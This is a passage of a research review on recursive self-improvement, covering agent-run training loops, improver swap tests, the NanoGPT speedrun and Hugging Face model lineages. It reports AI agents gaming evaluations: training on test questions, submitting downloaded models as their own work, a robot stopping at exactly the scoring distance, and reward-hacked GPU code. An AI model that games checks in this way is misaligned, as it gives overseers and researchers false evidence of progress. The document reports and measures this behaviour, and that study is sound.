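PostTrainBench forbids agents to train on the test questions or submit a different model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that reported violations include training on the test set and downloading models that had already been instruction-tuned. It also suggests that some of PostTrainBench's very specific rules may have been added in response to cheating in early trials.

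An agent that downloads the developer's fine-tuned model and submits it as its own work would score about 51%, higher than any honest entry in the table. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring entry would keep the cheat and discard the real improvements. PostTrainBench uses another language model to look for cheating, and any run it catches gets the base model's score. Most open projects have no such check. Downloading a better model is normal and useful in an open community, but if someone presents that model as the result of a new training method, other people will waste computing power on a method that doesn't work.

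Hidden test questions make memorised answers useless, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics experiment that tested each new skill on fresh scenes and a held-out task. It ran for 123 rounds and never completed its target task. The evaluation counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a set distance of an object, and the agent learned to stop at exactly that distance.

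The A-Evolve-Training project used a public leaderboard inside its loop. The score that guided its choices reached record highs, but performance on the outside target didn't improve. The project's developers did not count the result as recursive self-improvement.

Selection can also reduce cheating. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE²'s agents on writing faster GPU code, a kind of task the loop had never used. They counted an agent as reward hacking when its code ran faster in an isolated test but didn't bring the expected gain in real training. In only 38 test cases, the number of reward hacks fell from 21 (55%) for the original agent to 12 (32%) for the final one. The rate for Weco's human-built agent was 39%. The hidden tests may explain the drop because they favoured agents whose results held up elsewhere, but Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused it.

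### Better products and better improvers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng mainly object that researchers test the product of a loop and then draw conclusions about the loop itself. They examined 114 studies from a search that ended on 17 October 2026. Ninety describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and 26 of the 90 claim that the improver (the part that proposes changes) got better, which a better final score doesn't establish.

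Larger gains in later rounds don't show that the improver has gotten better either. Suppose any improver would add 1 point to system A and 8 points to system B. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, even though it is no better. More rounds of the same kind can't solve this problem.

Researchers can solve this with a swap test, in which they start the earlier and later improvers from the same system with the same budget and compare the results. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four report a swap test with matched budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each result independently.

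One weakness of the audit is that a language model did the first round of classification. When the model disagreed with a human coder, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. People checked the improver comparisons separately, so the figure of four out of 26 is more reliable than most of the audit's other figures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng say they have shown only that most studies haven't tested the claim, not that the loops fail.

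The experiments in this section do unevenly on the swap test:

| Experiment | Model proposing changes | Test of the improver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | Swap test, three runs each | Inconclusive |
| MASS, Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Swap test after one round | Later model won 64% |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Frontis-MA1, 35B (open) | None | n/a |
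| Weight editing, Fan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B (open) | None | n/a |
| Weight editing, Ling and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B (open) | Editable and frozen editors | No clear difference |

In AIDE²'s main run, Weco's human-built agent proposed every rewrite, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agent from step 47 as an improver, giving it and the human-built agent 50 steps each to improve the same system. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the new agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that was luck. Srikanth and colleagues say that a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive, and that the new agent was at least not obviously worse. A similar final grade is respectable against an agent that took two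 years to build, but it isn't evidence of recursive gain.

MASS has the best result for an open model. Lee and colleagues had the original model and the once-trained model each write workflows, then had the original model carry out both sets. The once-trained model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. They had trained the model only on doing tasks, so its better planning was a side effect. But the model had trained on eight of the 12 tasks in the comparison, language models picked the winners, and the test covered one step of a two-step chain.

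Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider two other swap tests relevant. In *MetaRSI*, an updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, while the original added 4.9. In an older study of the program STOP, the self-improved version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open-weight model. Whether a better improver helps may therefore depend on the strength of the model that runs it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper compares a run in which the improver could change with one in which it couldn't. This tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run, which matters to the system's users. But the improvers in the two runs soon work on different systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing the improver. The paper's reliance on programming scores is also open to doubt, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite evidence that a coding agent's own score can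 diverge from its descendants' performance.

Ling and colleagues made a similar comparison with weight editing. An editor that kept its original weights did about as well as one that received every edit, so getting better at maths didn't make the model a better editor. Fan and colleagues' experiment can't show whether an improved model edits better, because their edited model never edits anything. They call their work a first step toward a recursive loop and suggest letting the edited model run the next session. *Frontis-MA1* says that it does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement.

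Pourcel and colleagues may have come closer to a swap test than they intended in their ARC-AGI experiment. In each round, they fine-tuned the same base model on examples generated by the latest model. Because the base model stayed the same while the source of the training data changed, gains from one round to the next suggest that later models produced better training data. The effect is limited to one kind of puzzle.

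PostTrainBench can also serve as a rough swap test, because every agent starts with the same base models and has the same ten hours to work. When run in the same software, OpenAI's successive models scored 19.0%, 27.2% and 36.2%, which suggests that each was better than the last at improving other models. But the budgets match only in GPU time, and newer models may have seen more material about the benchmark in training. The scores also don't measure how much each model helped OpenAI build the next one.

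The same comparison would be informative for open models. A group could run Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 in identical software on all 28 combinations of base model and benchmark. This would take 280 H100-hours for each Kimi model, plus the cost of running the Kimi models themselves.

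## Public projects where many agents improve one training recipe

A training recipe is the code and settings used to train a model on text. Since March 2026, volunteers and companies have set agents to improve shared recipes in public. Most accounts of these projects come from the people who run them. These accounts can show that an agent improved a recipe at least once, and anyone can rerun the code where it is public. They are poor evidence of how often agents succeed, because few people write up an agent that found nothing. They also rarely show whether sharing helped, because almost nobody reruns a project without it.

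### One agent and one file

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. In it, an agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU, and checks the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it didn't train on. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old file. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

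Karpathy used the method on nanochat, a project for training small chatbots cheaply. In about 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 changes worth keeping. Together they cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* describes another run, where 276 experiments produced 29 improvements.

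Some of these changes may have looked good by luck. A calculation that Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied to self-improving agents implies that 700 useless changes with random measurement error would produce about six new best scores. After hundreds of tests on the same validation text, the agent may also have overfit by keeping changes that help only on that text. Or it may have found settings that help in a five-minute run but do harm in a longer one.

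Karpathy's follow-up test resolves much of this concern. The changes carried over to larger models, and the 11% gain comes from a different measure. nanochat's *Leaderboard* measures how long a model must train to beat GPT-2's CORE score, which combines 22 evaluations, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Overfitting to one validation set would be unlikely to produce that result. But a few of the 20 changes could still have had no effect, because the 11% gain is for all of them combined.

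### Sharing results among volunteers' agents

A few days after the release, Karpathy wrote that autoresearch should become "massively collaborative for agents", according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. His model for this was SETI@home, in which volunteers' home computers searched radio signals for signs of alien life.

In autoresearch@home, each agent reads the best recipe so far, proposes a change, tests it on its owner's GPU and publishes the result. A recipe with a lower loss becomes everyone's new baseline. The agents also publish failures, so others don't have to repeat them. BestHub describes a community run in which more than 80 agents carried out over 2,300 experiments in four days and reported ten findings about pretraining.

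One GPU running autoresearch continuously would complete about 1,150 experiments in four days, so the 80 agents did roughly as much work as two such GPUs. Many volunteers probably ran their agents for only a few hours.

Differences in hardware make results harder to share. According to the instructions for autoresearch, people with different machines can't compare results, because a faster card does more training in the same five minutes. A volunteer with an H100 could therefore set a record with a mediocre recipe. Even a recipe that is a real improvement on an H100 may run badly on other volunteers' cards. A shared project needs to rank results separately for each type of hardware, or retest winners on one standard machine.

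Hyperspace, a peer-to-peer network, has no central baseline. Its agents share their results with one another, and each decides what to adopt. On the first night, 35 agents ran 333 experiments, training small models on astrophysics papers. One agent found that Kaiming initialisation reduced the loss by 21%, and 23 others adopted it within hours.

Kaiming initialisation, a rule for choosing a network's random starting weights, dates from 2015 and was almost certainly covered in the training data of the language models behind the agents. A 21% gain from such a standard setting mostly means that the starting recipe was poor. Hyperspace later advertised 660 agents and 27,000 experiments, but this rediscovery seems to have remained its best-known result. The spread of Kaiming initialisation shows only that a useful setting can pass between strangers' agents without anyone directing it. It does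 not show that "Intelligence compounds continuously", as the project's description, Hyperspace's *AGI*, claims.

In a 2026 comparison with matched computing budgets, a decentralised team of agents reached a target loss 1.9 times as fast as autoresearch. The agents criticised one another's proposals before using GPU time and shared their successes and failures. This suggests that the benefits of sharing can outweigh the effort of coordination, but one research group designed the whole team. Neither autoresearch@home nor Hyperspace seems to have published a similar comparison for volunteers.

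Recursive, a start-up, has already beaten the volunteers on their own task. Its June 2026 announcement, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, reports a score of 0.9109 on the autoresearch task, compared with a previous best of 0.9372 (lower is better). Recursive's recipe reached the old score 1.3 times as fast. SuanNi's *Recursive AI’s First Results* describes the previous best as a community baseline. The result suggests that a company can organise sharing better than volunteers can, or pay for more of it. It isn't evidence against sharing itself, because Recursive's system also runs many lines of research in parallel and reuses discoveries between them.

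Agents can also pass on knowledge that isn't in the recipe. In Hugging Face's *Autoresearch for data*, agents choose the mix of training data in sessions of at most two hours. Each agent reads a diary where earlier agents recorded what they tried, how they interpreted the results and what seemed worth trying next. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a different part of the recipe to improve and lets all of them see the measured results of earlier trials. Public projects could copy either method with few resources.

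### The NanoGPT speedrun

The longest public record of improvements that build on one another is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest on GitHub. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenges contributors to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100s as fast as possible. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. Contributors may change almost anything except the underlying text. They must supply enough runs to show that luck alone would produce the result less than 1% of the time. Each record's code is public, and the next contributor starts from it.

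| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× |
| Mid-January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 15× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× |

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which came from 36 contributors. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas multiplied the speed by a further 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun by another 1.6. Together, these factors give roughly the 31-fold total. Most of the gain came from applying other people's research, but inventions became more common as borrowed ideas ran out. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.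 Many of the 2025 improvements existed only in the project's code when *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* described them.

In July, METR (2026) estimated that this had taken about 1,650 hours of human work by April 2026, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour. After January 2025, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, and this hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, that corresponds to a φ of about 1, where a constant research staff produces steady exponential progress. The figures rely on interviews with two contributors and rough estimates generated by a language model for everyone else, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

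The two contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Their experience is evidence against the view that experiments limit progress, at least at this scale.

The latest record is much harder to fit into a steady trend. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) reports cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. At 16 hours for each 1%, that would have taken about 2,900 hours, more than the whole contest had taken by April. Brunborg used the machine's idle processors to build a table of which tokens follow which phrases in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

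The hints help most with passages that a small model would never memorise, such as the parts of *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* in the validation text. On a handful of such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19 and gives the right token a probability above 80%. But most of the total gain comes from ordinary repeated phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

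This is an advance in predicting text, but it may not make a large model much cheaper to train, because large models train on far more text and can memorise more of it without a lookup table. The speedrun ranks entries by how soon they reach a loss of 3.28, and a lookup table speeds that up without teaching the model much about reasoning or code. Large developers are interested in related methods, though. METR notes that an earlier record-setting entry, which also looked up information about pairs of tokens, drew on ideas from DeepSeek's Engram.

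### Muon's route into larger models

The best-documented case of a speedrun idea reaching large models is Muon. It is an optimizer, the part of the recipe that decides how to change the weights after each batch of text. For a matrix of weights, the training error produces a matrix of proposed changes, G, which one can write as

G = U · S · Vᵀ

U and V describe a set of directions, and S gives the size of the change in each. Usually a few of these changes are much larger than the rest. Muon replaces G with approximately U · Vᵀ, which makes them all about the same size.

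Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales G down and applies a short formula to it five times, using only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. The effect on each size s is

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A change of size 0.1 grows to 0.34 and then 0.99, and after five rounds it is 0.71. A change that starts ten times larger, at size 1, ends at almost the same size, 0.70.

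Jordan developed much of this through an earlier speedrun for image classifiers, and got the idea of using such a formula from a draft by two academic researchers, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Muon set the third NanoGPT record in October 2024, cutting the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. With Muon, the model learned about 1.5 times as much from each example, while the extra computation added less than 2% to the running time. Jordan then used that month's whole recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the original size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline.

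Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 with Muon, and Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5, according to METR. Both are large open-weight models. Outsiders can't tell how many closed labs use Muon. Jordan concedes that some other speedrun methods probably won't work at scale. Most of the later records are changes of 1 or 2% to code for one small model on one type of machine.

Smaller projects have adopted more of the speedrun's improvements. In January 2026, Karpathy credited the speedrun for many of nanochat's improvements. By then, nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73, while GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. Nanochat accepts only changes that work at several model sizes, to limit overfitting to one model.

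### How agents compare with the human record

By March 2026, AI agents had shared credit with a person for four of the speedrun's 77 accepted records. METR judged all four to be fairly shallow, though not clearly shallower than recent human work. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contributor had missed. In June, Recursive's system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to Wang (2026). That time is not on Brunborg's list of records, so the project may not have accepted it in that form.

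METR also had agents try to improve on the March 2026 speedrun record, giving each up to $10,000 for GPUs and model use over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The same gains would have taken roughly $2,500–3,750 of human labour. Two older models appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated their runs. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but called the ideas "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

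The company Prime Intellect let agents use far more computing power. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers a version of the contest in which entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the fewest training steps wins. Over two weeks in May, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

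Both agents relied on human contributors for ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The winning recipe used a variant of Muon that a contributor had posted publicly. Claude noticed the variant only after its loop had stopped and staff restarted it, because neither agent reliably checked for new work while running. Staff intervened about 100 times, though many of these were only progress checks.

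In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, 18 models worked without internet access, starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then the best human entry, which was still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600.

| Model | Weights | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
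| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's software | Open | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's software | Open | 3,135 | 2,974 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20% |

The runs behind the best results lasted from under two days for GLM-5.2 to nearly nine for Fable 5, so the 24-hour column is the fairer comparison. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better, repeating borderline experiments and retrying failed ideas after changing the recipe. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

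### Applying the four tests

These projects are strongest at passing gains on to later work. A speedrun record is working code that the next contributor has to beat, so gains accumulate by default. Improvements such as a better optimizer also transfer to new models more easily than a merge or fine-tune does, because they aren't tied to one set of weights. The Muon optimizer went from training image classifiers to training a small language model and then Kimi K2.

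Selection works well when there are few contributors. A test that passes 1% of useless entries is strict for someone who submits a few entries a year. But GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in METR's experiment, and if all of them had been useless, six or seven would have passed a first test. Retesting catches most of these, but it can't catch reward hacking, such as an agent's rule that stopped training as soon as the loss touched the target. The maintainer in METR's test had to spot that by reading the code, and agents can write entries much faster than one volunteer can read them.

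The evidence for recursive gain is mixed. Faster training makes experiments cheaper. At nanochat's price of about $24 an hour for eight H100s, a run of the original recipe costs $18, and a run of the March 2026 record costs 57 cents. But as training time halved, the human work needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same, whereas Sunehag's condition requires it to fall. The contributors METR interviewed said better tools and intuition had roughly offset the growing scarcity of ideas.

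The models that these recipes produce are also far too weak to do research, so a better recipe improves the agents only if someone uses it to train a large model. Most of this feedback loop has already happened with Muon. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, and Prime Intellect then had two later Kimi models work on improving a recipe based on Muon. With the same software, Kimi K2.7 saved 50 steps in 24 hours and Kimi K3 saved 155. This is close to the swap test proposed earlier for Kimi models, since both started with the same recipe and hardware. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, so the 105-step gap probably isn't just luck. However, K3's training data may have included more about the speedrun, and nobody knows how much of its improvement over K2.7 came from better public recipes. To complete the loop, a developer would have to train a large model with something K3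 discovered.

Independence is the weakest point, since most of these agents run on closed models. The two best agents in METR's test and both agents Prime Intellect used in May came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could raise prices or refuse access. By August, volunteers had a reasonable substitute in K3, which beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although after a day it had saved only about 60% as many steps as Fable 5. But K3 came from Moonshot, which also did the only large training run in the circuit.

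## What the record of public models shows

Speedruns and research agents involve fairly small groups. Most open models are shared on Hugging Face, which hosted 2.96 million public models by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a report by Hugging Face. Many uploaders name the model they started from, so researchers can trace who builds on whose work across far more models than an experiment could include. However, they can rarely tell whether a new model is better than the one it was built from.

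### How researchers reconstruct family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face in July 2025. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent's name and the kind of change made: fine-tuning, an adapter, a merge, or quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link models to their parents. They did not compare the weights, so a false or missing tag produces a false or missing link.

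Missing tags are common. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 30% of models name a parent and over 60% have no documentation. Laufer and colleagues, however, found a documentation page, or model card, for 67%. The two groups may have treated blank or automatically written cards differently.

A blank parent tag is correct for a base model, which has no parent. But if a model in the middle of a chain lacks the tag, one long lineage looks like two short ones.

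### Wide families and short lineages

Laufer and colleagues counted chains of fine-tuned models. Since they left merges out of this count, each model has at most one parent, and the numbers also show how many models have a known ancestor of each kind:

| Known ancestor | Fine-tuned models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 191,072 | 100% |
| Grandparent | 40,922 | 21% |
| Great-grandparent | 10,965 | 6% |

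About four in five fine-tunes with a known parent have no recorded grandparent. Missing tags inflate this share. If uploaders had tagged only a random half of the true links, the real share with a grandparent would be about 43%. The error is probably smaller than that, because models that other people build on tend to be well known and better labelled.

The families are also very wide. Laufer and colleagues count 119.8 million pairs of siblings, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune. A few popular models have thousands of children each, and most of those children have no children of their own. In Horwitz and colleagues' map, at least 79% of models have no known descendants.

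A few lineages are nearly 40 generations long, counting merges. Horwitz and colleagues found that merges are about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Long chains of merges formed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but late rounds of merging brought little improvement.

A generation in the record may also involve very little work. Hobbyists often fine-tune a copy of Google's Gemma 3 4B that Unsloth compressed to need less memory. Google pretrained the base model and tuned it to follow instructions, Unsloth compressed it, and a hobbyist then fine-tuned the result. The hobbyist's model is therefore in the fourth generation, although only one person outside Google has tried to improve it.

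### What changes between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also tracked how models' descriptions change from parent to child. About 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, and about 23% have a different task. Licences usually change from restrictive to permissive, even where this may break the parent's terms. Children also support fewer languages, and when only one remains, it is usually English.

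Sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a child would differ from its parent by only one. Something therefore pushes the children in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues suggest market pressure and developers' habits. Shared software could also explain part of the resemblance, since people who use the same fine-tuning library will often get the same tags and model card template.

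These traits describe a model's label and reveal little about its ability, but they affect how easily later contributors can learn from earlier work, and the trend is bad. A derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards marked as software-generated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Someone who finds an excellent fine-tune can copy its weights, but often can't find out what made it good or repeat the work on a newer base model.

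### How many derivatives are compressed copies

Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives, although counts vary. Hugging Face gave a total of 151,448 in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. The two narrower counts are fairly consistent, since the 180–210 new Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face reported per day would add about 29,000 between March and August. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), but it presumably uses a broader definition.

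Many derivatives are the same model in a smaller file. The August report found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format mostly used to run compressed models on ordinary computers. Qwen's developers had published only 54 of them. If the total of 151,448 includes these conversions, they make up 19% of it, and counting other compressed formats would raise the share of compressed copies.

A second estimate comes from Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*. Cebrian analysed about 45,000 links from text-generating models to their children:

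| Type of link | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22,928 | 51% |
| Merging | 11,594 | 26% |
| Quantisation | 10,487 | 23% |
| Adapter | 97 | 0.2% |

Merges appear several times in the sample because they have several parents, so the true share of compressed copies is somewhat higher than 23%. The sample also contains almost no adapters, which are common elsewhere on the site. A fifth to a quarter is a reasonable guess for language models as a whole, but individual families vary widely. Of the 18 direct children of one IBM Granite model, 13 are compressed copies.

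The share is probably rising. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of GGUF repositories grew by 464%, while the number for the site's main model library grew by 16%. Compression lets more people run and experiment with a model, but it doesn't make the model more capable and usually makes it slightly less so. A count of derivatives is therefore a poor measure of improvement. It also includes fine-tunes that may not have improved anything.

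Hugging Face's download figures support the same conclusion. Models from independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Hugging Face says these developers focused on compressing, adapting and redistributing base models. They have a lot of influence over which models people can run, but much less over how capable those models are.

### Whether descendants perform better than their ancestors

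Nobody seems to have tested whether long lineages produce better models than short ones, partly because fewer than 15% of models on Hugging Face have a reported accuracy score.

Tamura and colleagues come closest, since they combined model family trees with scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their simplest method predicted a model's answer to each question by averaging the results of its close relatives. On 200 test models from many families, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.26 for a method that used each model's size, architecture and type. A more complicated method, which also looked for patterns in the models' answers, reached 0.58.

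Tamura and colleagues also conclude that a child's knowledge and reasoning stay close to its parent's, while its ability to follow instructions changes a lot. In a test on derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B, a model's score correlated with its relatives' scores at 0.61 on a reasoning benchmark, but only 0.18 on an instruction-following one. The conclusion is plausible because fine-tuning often changes how a model answers more than what it knows. But with only 18 models in the test, a gap that large could easily be chance. In the larger test of 200 models, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.38 and 0.37.

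A high correlation between parent and child scores doesn't show progress. The correlation would be the same whether every child scored ten points above its parent or only matched it. Tamura and colleagues show that performance is partly inherited, which recursive improvement requires, but not that it rises from one generation to the next.

Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants. Downloads are evidence of popularity, and people may choose merges because they are better or because merges were at the top of a public leaderboard.

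A proper test would use new, hidden questions to compare models that are different numbers of generations removed from the same base model. It would also have to account for selection, because people build on models that already look good. A model with ten generations of descendants was probably above average to begin with, so its descendants may score well because of its quality rather than the ten rounds of work that followed.

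### Whether the work reaches the next base model

A new base model usually starts a new family in the record, because developers pretrain it from scratch. Laufer and colleagues count even the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, which were released together, as separate families.

Hugging Face cites a finding that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families grew quickly and then levelled off. Qwen derivatives as a group, however, keep growing steadily, which Hugging Face attributes partly to Alibaba's regular releases. The community is therefore always working on something new, but it starts from models that Alibaba releases.

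Cebrian studied how one major ability, image understanding, entered the families of open language models. Of 22,928 fine-tunes with a text-only parent, only 50 (0.2%) were vision-language models. One would expect many more if abilities built up through community fine-tuning. About 60% of vision-language models had no known parent, and most of the rest descended from other vision-language models. Cebrian compares this to founder effects in biology, where a few individuals start a new population and their traits spread through it.

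Vision may be unusually hard to add, because it requires attaching a new component and training on a large collection of images, which is much more work than an ordinary fine-tune. Cebrian points out that many vision-language models reuse a text model internally, so some of the apparent newcomers have ancestors that their developers didn't list in the tags. The result is good evidence that routine fine-tuning did not bring vision into these families. It is much weaker evidence on whether fine-tuning could gradually improve a skill that a model already has, such as mathematics.

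Tags also can't show the most likely ways for community work to reach a new base model. The Muon optimizer went from the speedruns into Kimi K2, but no tag records this because Muon is a method and has no weights. Tags don't record the contributions of datasets, bug fixes or published experiments either. Hugging Face therefore shows a new base model as the start of a new tree of weights, even though the model builds on earlier research.

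Large developers sometimes build directly on other organisations' weights. According to The AI Wire, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 started from Chinese ones. Weights therefore pass between organisations with no common owner, but mostly from one company to another.

### Who makes the leading open models

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. In almost every month of 2026, the largest new open model from a Chinese lab was bigger than anything an American lab released. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu publish almost no models below 70 billion parameters, while Alibaba and Tencent publish models of all sizes.

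Download counts are a weak guide to which models are best. Fortune reports that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far in 2026. But none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and 13 of them dated from 2022. One small model for comparing the meanings of sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Software downloads such models automatically, often many times, whereas a trillion-parameter model has few possible users.

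Companies can also stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba and Meta both published the weights of earlier models, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from spring 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that Hugging Face has noticed stricter licences on some recent large models.

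The trend is mixed. In August, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Alibaba published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as the first of Alibaba's top-tier Max models that anyone can download. But the public version handles only text, while Alibaba's own version also processes images.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap range from three months to eight:

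| Published | Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| 2026 | CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6–7 |

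Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap between open and closed models. Epoch's general estimates use its Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds how long ago the best closed model was at about the same level. It then averages these lags to estimate the gap.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

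That calculation ignores the uncertainty in the scores. K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, a range wider than the average gap between open and closed models. Epoch therefore recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model is ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This lenient rule gives the published figure of four months. If the open model must instead have a strictly higher score, the gap is six months.

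The same index supports a third figure. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four, six and more than eight months can therefore all be valid readings of Epoch's data.

CAISI measured a single DeepSeek model, while Epoch uses whichever open model is best on each day. DeepSeek could be eight months behind while another open developer is closer to the frontier.

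The choice of test also affects the measured gap. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise scores on public ones. The general index relies on public benchmarks, so it may understate the gap. Closed labs also don't release some of their best models, so outside tests miss part of the gap. The cyber and furniture figures suggest that open models are further behind on some specialised skills, but a lag of six or seven months is close to the general figure under the stricter counting rule, so the difference may come partly from the choice of rule.

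The most recent estimate, published on 16 October 2026, covers cyber skills. The best open model in that test was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Epoch's latest general estimate dates from May, before Kimi K3 was released. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes K3 as the best open model at its release, and K3 also did well in Prime Intellect's optimizer contest. The general gap may have narrowed temporarily in the summer, but one contest is not enough to establish that.

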